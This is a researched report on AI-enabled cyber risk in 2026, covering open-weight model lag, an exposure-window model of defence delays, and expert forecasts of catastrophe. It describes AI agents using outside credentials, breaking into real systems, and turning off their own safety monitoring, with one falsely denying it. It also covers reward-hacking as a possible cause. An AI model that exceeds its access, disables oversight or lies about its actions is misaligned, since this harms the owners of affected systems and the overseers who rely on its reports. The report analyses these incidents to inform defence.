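| 3.1% | Scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files | Scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
| 9 | Test runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions | 43 runs with internet access |
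| 4 | Incidents in which Claude models got into real systems | About 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to hacking |
| 19 | Cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by mid-October | Unknown |
| 17,613 | Agent actions that Hugging Face recovered from one breach | One incident |

Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, while four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million. The first rate is high because every run gave a model with strong hacking skills both a motive and a way out. The second is low largely because most of the transcripts offered neither. The rate for an agent working on a customer's spreadsheet is probably between the two, but these figures aren't enough to estimate it.

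The number of organisations affected can be much larger than the number of cases. The Hugging Face breach is one case, but eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four do not show that OpenAI's models behave worse, because OpenAI's page includes behaviour that never reached an outside system, while Anthropic's count covers only unauthorised access to other people's systems.

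Both totals are best read as minimums. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and OpenAI took months to find most of its own. A developer that looks harder will report more cases, so a rising count may reflect better monitoring, worse behaviour, or both.

### Lost control or poor security?

On one reading, these incidents are ordinary security failures. The agents pursued the tasks they were given, in environments with security holes that the people in charge should have closed. They were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI concludes in its report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic took this view of its own incidents in a letter to Congress, describing them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. If this reading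 is right, better sandboxes should largely solve the problem.

On the other reading, the incidents are early signs of lost control. Agents looked for ways past the limits people had set, shared what they found and continued after responders had intervened. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks training may have taught them to do this. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that when a scoring program fails to detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the model and makes cheating more likely next time. The model would keep such a habit in any environment, including a well-secured one.

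Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later walked back its letter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both an operational security failure and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two causes together fit the evidence better than either alone. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems in the four incidents. But AISI had switched on internet access on purpose, and most of its runs stayed within scope, so something about the model's behaviour must explain why nine did not.

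"Lost control" is also an overstatement if it means that the developers could no longer stop their systems. OpenAI shut down the research model within days of learning what it had done. None of the published cases shows an agent pursuing a long-term aim of its own or surviving an attempt to switch it off. Three of the four conditions for learning from harm held reasonably well, since society survived the incidents, investigators traced them and the developers made corrections. The fourth, noticing the harm, was the weakest, and it is also the one that more capable models could most easily undermine.

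The readings lead to different predictions about what happens once developers have secured their test environments. Incidents should become rare if the environments were the main problem, but misbehaviour should turn up elsewhere if the models' habits matter more. It is too early to tell which is right. OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June, which looks encouraging, but many took two or three months to find, so much of what happened in August and September could still have been undiscovered by mid-October. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them had then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation that satisfied it.

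## How fast dangerous capabilities spread and defences follow

OpenAI could halt its research model, but nobody can recall an equivalent model once people have downloaded it, so restricting access to a dangerous capability mostly delays its spread. How useful the delay is depends on how long it lasts and what defenders get done in that time. Researchers have measured the delay fairly well, but good figures on repairs are scarce.

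### Where the idea of an adaptation buffer comes from

The term comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts by noting that training the best model of the day costs more every year, while reaching any fixed level of performance costs less. Bernardi and colleagues report that Pilz, Heim and Brown described the falling cost in 2023 and attributed it to better training algorithms and hardware.

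A government that fears that novices will hack the power grid therefore has to keep a fixed level of skill away from a growing number of people. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

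She therefore treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as a limited time to prepare. She counts this time from when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Developers can extend it by delaying the release of open equivalents, and researchers can extend it by forecasting earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps a novice.

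Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several threats might also arrive at once. She does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with misused technology but none with machines more capable than themselves.

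### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. Estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of two. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out on 16 June 2026.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a composite of difficult general tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was as capable overall as a model from December 2025, six months earlier, and as capable at hacking as one from February 2026, four months earlier.

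Even for hacking alone, Britain's AI Security Institute got two estimates of how far the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four months on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

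Part of the spread comes from differences in the kind of task. A long attack requires planning as well as hacking skill, and AISI could not tell which of the two GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show what a model can do against a weakly defended target.

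Public tests are another source of disagreement, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI tested models on a public set of software repair problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 80%. GLM-5.2 looks much closer to the frontier on the public test, though this may be partly because that test is nearly solved, which leaves little room for the best models' scores to differ.

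Statistical noise also makes it hard to measure how far open-weight models lag. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. One of them, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. However, the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, and the top of that range is above the 158 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The data for Kimi K2.6 are therefore compatible with no lag, but also with a lag of eight months.

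Averaging over more comparisons improves estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* sets score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one.

Even an accurate lag can give the wrong impression of what open models can do now. It measures how long ago closed models passed the open model's level, but doesn't show how far they have climbed since. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would take about seven months to close, not four. Both figures can be right if the frontier has recently moved faster than its long-run average.

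#### The models that followed

The gap of under five months between Mythos Preview in April and an open equivalent in late August depends on what counts as equivalent. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. But Fasano and colleagues found that both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could build complete attacks without human help, so GLM-5.3 had apparently crossed the same threshold despite being less capable. That threshold probably matters more to criminals than the remaining difference in capability, because they only need an attack that works.

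Moonshot's Kimi models show how quickly a single developer can catch up. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

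| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a long attack |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
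| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, long attacks | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

A planner could reasonably assume that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking. The trend is less clear. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. But in December AISI thought the lag had broadly held since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, though the data are too noisy for such a small change to mean much.

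### Cheaper capabilities and copied ones

A model that anyone can download is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) cites Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who says the most capable closed models need what are functionally supercomputers. A criminal gang can rent servers to run an open model, but a teenager with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less. The adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, is therefore longer against amateurs than against organised criminals.

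Running costs also fall quickly. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both an open model and a comparable closed model could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost 28 cents, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These are advertised prices, and an attacker who rents hardware may pay more, but at 28 cents an attempt a criminal can afford to fail most of the time.

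A developer can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes only ordinary access to the stronger model, so the developer doesn't have to steal its weights. In 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. According to The Decoder, the results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend the accusation some support, since the model was much weaker at building attacks than at other tasks. Distillation might produce that pattern because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs would include few examples of hacking.

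That evidence is circumstantial, because a developer that neglected hacking would produce a similar model. It also doesn't show how many months distillation saves. If the saving is large, withholding a model entirely should lengthen the buffer more than releasing it with safeguards, because outsiders would have no answers to copy.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

Attackers have usually needed some time to turn an announced flaw into a working attack. They can compare the software before and after a patch to work out what the flaw was, but few people have the expertise to do this. AI has largely removed that constraint. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Microsoft Windows, and the model built eight working attacks from each set. The Windows attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, even though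 Mythos Preview had no source code to read.

Anthropic's Mythos model took 31 minutes to produce its first demonstration that a Windows flaw was exploitable, and the slowest of its eight complete attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The researchers tested it only on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers.

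Real attackers are moving at a similar speed. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two flaws in developer tools, one exploited 20 hours after disclosure and the other after 9 hours 41 minutes. These are striking cases, and attackers may take much longer to exploit a typical flaw, if they ever do.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw before any user receives the fix. Firefox's code is public, so its developers' fixes are visible before users receive an update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and none of them could have installed a patch before it shipped. Only the software's maker can close that gap, by shipping the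 fix sooner or hiding it until it ships.

Defenders move more slowly. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch, as Anthropic explains, so the details can stay private for up to about four and a half months. Installing the patch takes further time, because IT departments often test it first in case it crashes something, and many patches require them to take systems offline, Axios reports. WannaCry and Slammer hit organisations that had not installed patches released two and six months earlier, respectively.

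Together, these delays mean that a slow organisation needs roughly six to ten months from the discovery of a flaw. The open-weight lag of four to seven months is long enough only in the best case.

The organisations least able to keep up are often the ones people depend on. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The same article also gives an example in favour of open release, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, to help stop an attack by OpenAI's agents, which ran on a closed model.

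### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of whether defenders can use the buffer. Early access clearly worked as a way of finding flaws, since the partners found more than 10,000 before a comparable open model appeared.

Repair went much more slowly, and finding flaws faster does not help much when the people who fix them are already at capacity. In its May update, Anthropic separately described its own scan of thousands of open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers. It had by then told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75 (14%). The update came within about two months of the launch, so most of those maintainers were still inside the usual 90 days. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches and were already dealing with a flood of worthless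 AI-written bug reports.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

By September, Anthropic was reporting that the projects concerned had fixed 421 findings. The security company VulnCheck tried to check this against Anthropic's public ledger and found that the numbers did not agree. For instance, the main ledger contained 82 flaws with entries in the standard international catalogue, while the separate list of such entries had 70. VulnCheck suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. It did not conclude that the fixes were imaginary, and it still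 considered such AI tools very valuable. Maintainers can fix a flaw without giving it a catalogue entry.

Even if all 421 fixes are real, a maintainer's fix protects only the users who install it. Nobody has published the most important figure, the number of vulnerable systems that their owners repaired between April and late August. There is also no comparison group. Attackers might have missed some of the flaws for years, in which case finding them early gained little, but they might have found others in September. The project seems to have helped large, well-staffed companies most, which were probably the safest to begin with.

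### The exposure-window model

A little arithmetic shows why a buffer can be useful and still too short. Let D be the time that defenders need, counted from a capability's first appearance at the frontier. Let B be the adaptation buffer. The exposure window W is then

W = D − B, or zero if B is longer than D

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose defenders need 18 months, the buffer is 6 months, and a new dangerous capability appears every 6 months.

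| | Appears at the frontier | Becomes widely available | Defence in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability 1** | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| **Capability 2** | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| **Capability 3** | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| **Capability 4** | Month 18 | Month 24 | Month 36 |

Each capability leaves society exposed for 12 months. From month 12 onwards, two capabilities are always available and undefended, because a new window of exposure opens whenever an old one closes. The reactive period therefore never ends, even though defenders succeed every time. In general, if a new capability arrives every A months and each leaves society exposed for W months, the average number of open windows is W / A.

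| Illustrative case | Defence time | Buffer | Time between capabilities | Exposure window | Undefended at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 2 |
| Defence twice as fast | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1, half of the time |
| Buffer twice as long | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| Arrival half as fast | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
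| Defence as short as the buffer | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | None | 0 |

Halving the defence time removes three quarters of the window in this example, because the buffer already covers part of the defence time. Taking a month off the defence time shortens the window as much as adding a month to the buffer. Slower arrival of new capabilities leaves each window as long as before, but creates quiet intervals between windows once capabilities arrive more than 12 months apart. The reactive period ends completely only if the buffer covers the whole defence time or new dangerous capabilities stop arriving.

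Good forecasts also reduce D. If defenders start work three months before a capability appears, they finish three months sooner, so D falls by three months.

The model leaves out several things, mostly in ways that make it too optimistic. It assumes that each defence takes the same time however many others are under way. But the same engineers work on all of them, so D grows when many windows are open at once, as the overloaded open-source maintainers found. The buffer can also end early, because some criminals buy resold access to closed models instead of waiting for an open one. Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. One defence may cover several capabilities. For example, a hospital that replaces an old system also removes its undiscovered flaws. AI can also write and test patches, which should shorten D.

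No single value of D describes a whole society, because an average hides the organisations that are slowest to repair their systems. With a buffer of six months, a bank that repairs its systems in three months has no exposure window, while a school that needs two years is exposed for 18 months.

### Checking the model against autumn 2026

If the model is right, attacks should rise soon after a capability becomes widely available, and the slowest organisations should suffer most. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, just after GLM-5.3's weights became public. The Five Eyes intelligence allies had already warned on 22 June that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, but infighting in Washington was slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

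The timing fits, but the kind of attack fits less well, since in the NCSC's view ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. In mid-September, Sanabria (2026) had similarly reported in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he saw plenty of evidence that attackers used AI, but no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. He guessed that criminals could still exploit so many flaws several years old that they had no reason to look for new ones.

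Most of the weaknesses that attackers exploited in autumn 2026 had been open for years, and AI allowed more people to exploit them faster. The harm from a weakness depends on how many attackers use it as well as how long it stays open. A society with many neglected weaknesses can therefore suffer a sharp rise in attacks even if no new capability has outpaced its defences. It is encouraging that the remedies already exist, but a longer buffer would have helped little, because organisations that had ignored a patch for three years would probably have ignored it for another six months.

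The surge in critical flaws disclosed in "Black October" was closer to what the model describes. Lambert notes reports that emergency response teams were under strain, which he interprets as the system working. But the disclosures include many flaws found by defenders. A month of record disclosures may make software more dangerous at first but safer by the following spring.

The largest figure comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate therefore rose at least about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.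 The warning supports the view that the problem is international, but it does not measure how many attacks there have been.

#### How much of the rise is due to AI?

A breach appears in official figures only if somebody notices it and reports it. The number of reports is roughly

reports = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims notice and report

If alarming news makes victims twice as likely to check their systems and come forward, an eightfold rise in reports would mean that breaches had risen fourfold. Reports can also multiply without any extra attacks, because a break-in at one supplier may oblige dozens of its customers to report. None of the published figures separates these effects.

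It is also hard to establish that an attacker used AI, because a phishing message or a piece of attack code may look the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI-assisted attacks also predate GLM-5.3. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream had already found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in the week that Z.ai announced the model.

Better evidence comes from measures that do not depend on victims, such as the newly exposed ARTEX control consoles that researchers found by scanning the internet. Together with the NCSC's account of the tools involved, they make it likely that AI contributed substantially to the rise. The evidence is not enough to estimate AI's share precisely, and it certainly does not show that AI caused the whole eightfold increase.

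Security professionals also disagree about how bad this could become. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that breached Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, survive on the network or evade the police. Johnson quotes several experts who think established controls can largely manage the threat. Autumn's attacks are consistent with their view if it means only that the controls exist, since hospitals and small agencies have had access to most of them for years.

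### How biology differs

AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields, and biology shows why most clearly. A model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan point out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that somebody who wants to release a dangerous virus also needs materials, specialised equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

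Each of those steps gives defenders a chance to intervene that they don't have with software. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Governments can track hazardous materials and pay trusted experts to try to obtain them, to find gaps in the controls. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they keep working after a model's weights are public.

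Access to sensitive biological information may spread much as hacking skill does. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered questions about such information far more often than the American models it tested, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the models answered, but not whether the answers were correct. Anyone running an open model on their own machines can also remove its refusals altogether. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

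The defences are slower to build. Toner's examples include universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better outbreak detection, most of which take years. A failure is also much harder to learn from. The companies that lost data in autumn 2026 could restore their systems and install the missing patches. A vaccine developed after an outbreak begins can save many people, but it comes too late for those who have already died.

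A short exposure window therefore matters far more in biology. If the chance of a catastrophic release were 0.5% in each month of exposure, again an illustrative number, a 12-month window would carry about a 6% chance of at least one release, and a 3-month window about 1.5%. Defenders can use what they learn from the first ordinary cyberattacks to close the window, but the first engineered pandemic might itself be the catastrophe, so the defence has to be ready before the window opens.

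## How long a reactive period could last: surveys and forecasts

People who ask how long society will have to keep reacting to AI harms may mean different things. Some want to know when a first catastrophe could happen. Others want to know how long new harms will keep arriving before defences against them, which is the length of the reactive period itself. Still others want to know when AI will become so capable that reacting no longer works, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

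The answers can be decades apart. A society could suffer a catastrophe in 2029, survive it and still be reacting to smaller harms in 2060. It could also avoid catastrophe while its schools and hospitals stay a year behind attackers for a generation. A short reactive period isn't necessarily good, since it could end because defenders caught up or because an AI system took away people's ability to respond.

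Forecasters have mostly estimated when a catastrophe might occur and when very capable AI might arrive, so anyone who wants to know how long defences will lag has to infer it from those estimates.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The most widely reported figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the five years to September 2030.

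Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things that are hard to measure, such as democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale.

That figure is for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. The experts also rated a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In that scenario, only five of the 24 risks still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, although all 24 have at least a 5% chance.

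| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 18% | 11% |
| **AI misalignment** | About 17% | 9% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 16.6% | 7% |

(The other two risks above 10% with mitigations are environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.)

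The difference between the columns is the experts' estimate of how much prevention would reduce the risk. For dangerous capabilities, the reduction is nearly half. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years, the chance of catastrophe falls from about 4.7% a year to about 2.5%. That is a large gain from merely cost-effective measures. But if the lower rate lasted for 30 years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would still be about 54%.

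The estimate is rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short. One expert may have imagined a licensing law and another a few voluntary audits. Risks rated high also had more room to fall. The experts did not say which measures would work, so the difference reflects their confidence in sensible policy generally and can't be attributed to any particular law.

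Combining the 18 risks into one figure would also be a mistake. If each had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single cause would set off either all of them or none, the chance would be 10%. Nobody asked the experts for a combined figure, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating one because the categories overlap.

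Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition of catastrophe only further down. That definition also covers a loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths, which is about ten times the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack. The percentages in these estimates therefore combine catastrophes that a society could survive and learn from with ones that it could not.

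### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from 339 selected experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. LEAP asked about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median forecasts.

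The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031. Their most common guesses about the cause were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

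Another question used a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
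|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid AI progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians with no scenario specified as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

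In the table's rapid scenario, the medians imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. The typical expert seems to expect this rate to fall by only about half, much less than the large and lasting fall that Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" view needs. This inference is loose because the medians for different dates may come from different people.

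The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. LEAP's estimate of 16% by 2031 should be the higher one, because an event that kills 50 people is far easier to cause than harm that kills a million. But the experts in the Delphi study gave 21.5% to one category of risk alone, and by an earlier date. This is partly because LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi experts could count all the harm from a risk over five years, including harm to democracy. The rest of the difference is probably due to who answered each survey.

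#### The nearest thing to a forecast of duration

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses come closest to measuring how long defences will lag. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If it progresses rapidly, those forecasts rise to $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031.

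Losses do not fall on either path. Although fraud makes up much of these losses, the figures suggest that the typical expert expects the reactive period in this field to outlast 2031 even if AI progress is disappointing. Even on the rapid path, losses grow by about 22% a year after 2025, down from about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Some of the panel may expect defences to improve, or may simply expect fast growth to slow.

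### How far to trust the panels

The Delphi study's experts are specialists in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited by the researchers or suggested by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

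However, specialists may be worried because of what they know, so a less worried panel isn't necessarily a better one. Superforecasters also aren't always less worried than experts, since they thought LEAP's 50-death event was more likely than the experts did.

Wording can matter as much as selection. LEAP's experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario for AI progress fitted best. Their estimate was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the chance they gave to rapid progress by 2030. A forecaster who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, as one of them noted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

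Forecasters have a decent record over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events happened about as often as people had predicted, although there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no base rate.

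Long-range forecasts that can be checked have been wrong in both directions. Most experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster than they did. With AI, forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates for human-level systems closer, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

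Effects on society seem harder to predict than capabilities. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree radically with him about AI's future, call its technical predictions eerily accurate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This makes it hard to predict when a reactive period will end, because the timing depends on hospitals, police forces and software firms at least as much as on models.

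### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies build with it and from the slow process of people and organisations changing their habits to use those products. A breakthrough can speed up invention without doing much to speed up product development or adoption.

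Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors were widespread but had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

They find the same lag with AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 cases where software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.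 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Even popular products take time to change how people work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and both have surely risen since.

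Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in the later guide is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome between a new capability and its consequences. They do not expect this to change if AI starts improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the pace of real-world experiments. They accept that emotional dependence on chatbots surprised most observers, and they expect that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw.

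#### Attackers do not have to wait

The obstacles they describe mainly slow legitimate users, which weakens their argument. A ransomware gang doesn't need a regulator's approval, a redesigned factory or a tool that works every time. It can download a new model almost as soon as it is available and try it on a thousand targets the same week.

Slow adoption can make matters worse because it also slows defence. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool will probably not adopt automated patching in one year. In the exposure-window model, slow adoption by defenders lengthens the defence time, while the buffer depends on how fast attackers can get the capability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's economic effects will take decades, the same slow adoption could leave defenders exposed for decades.

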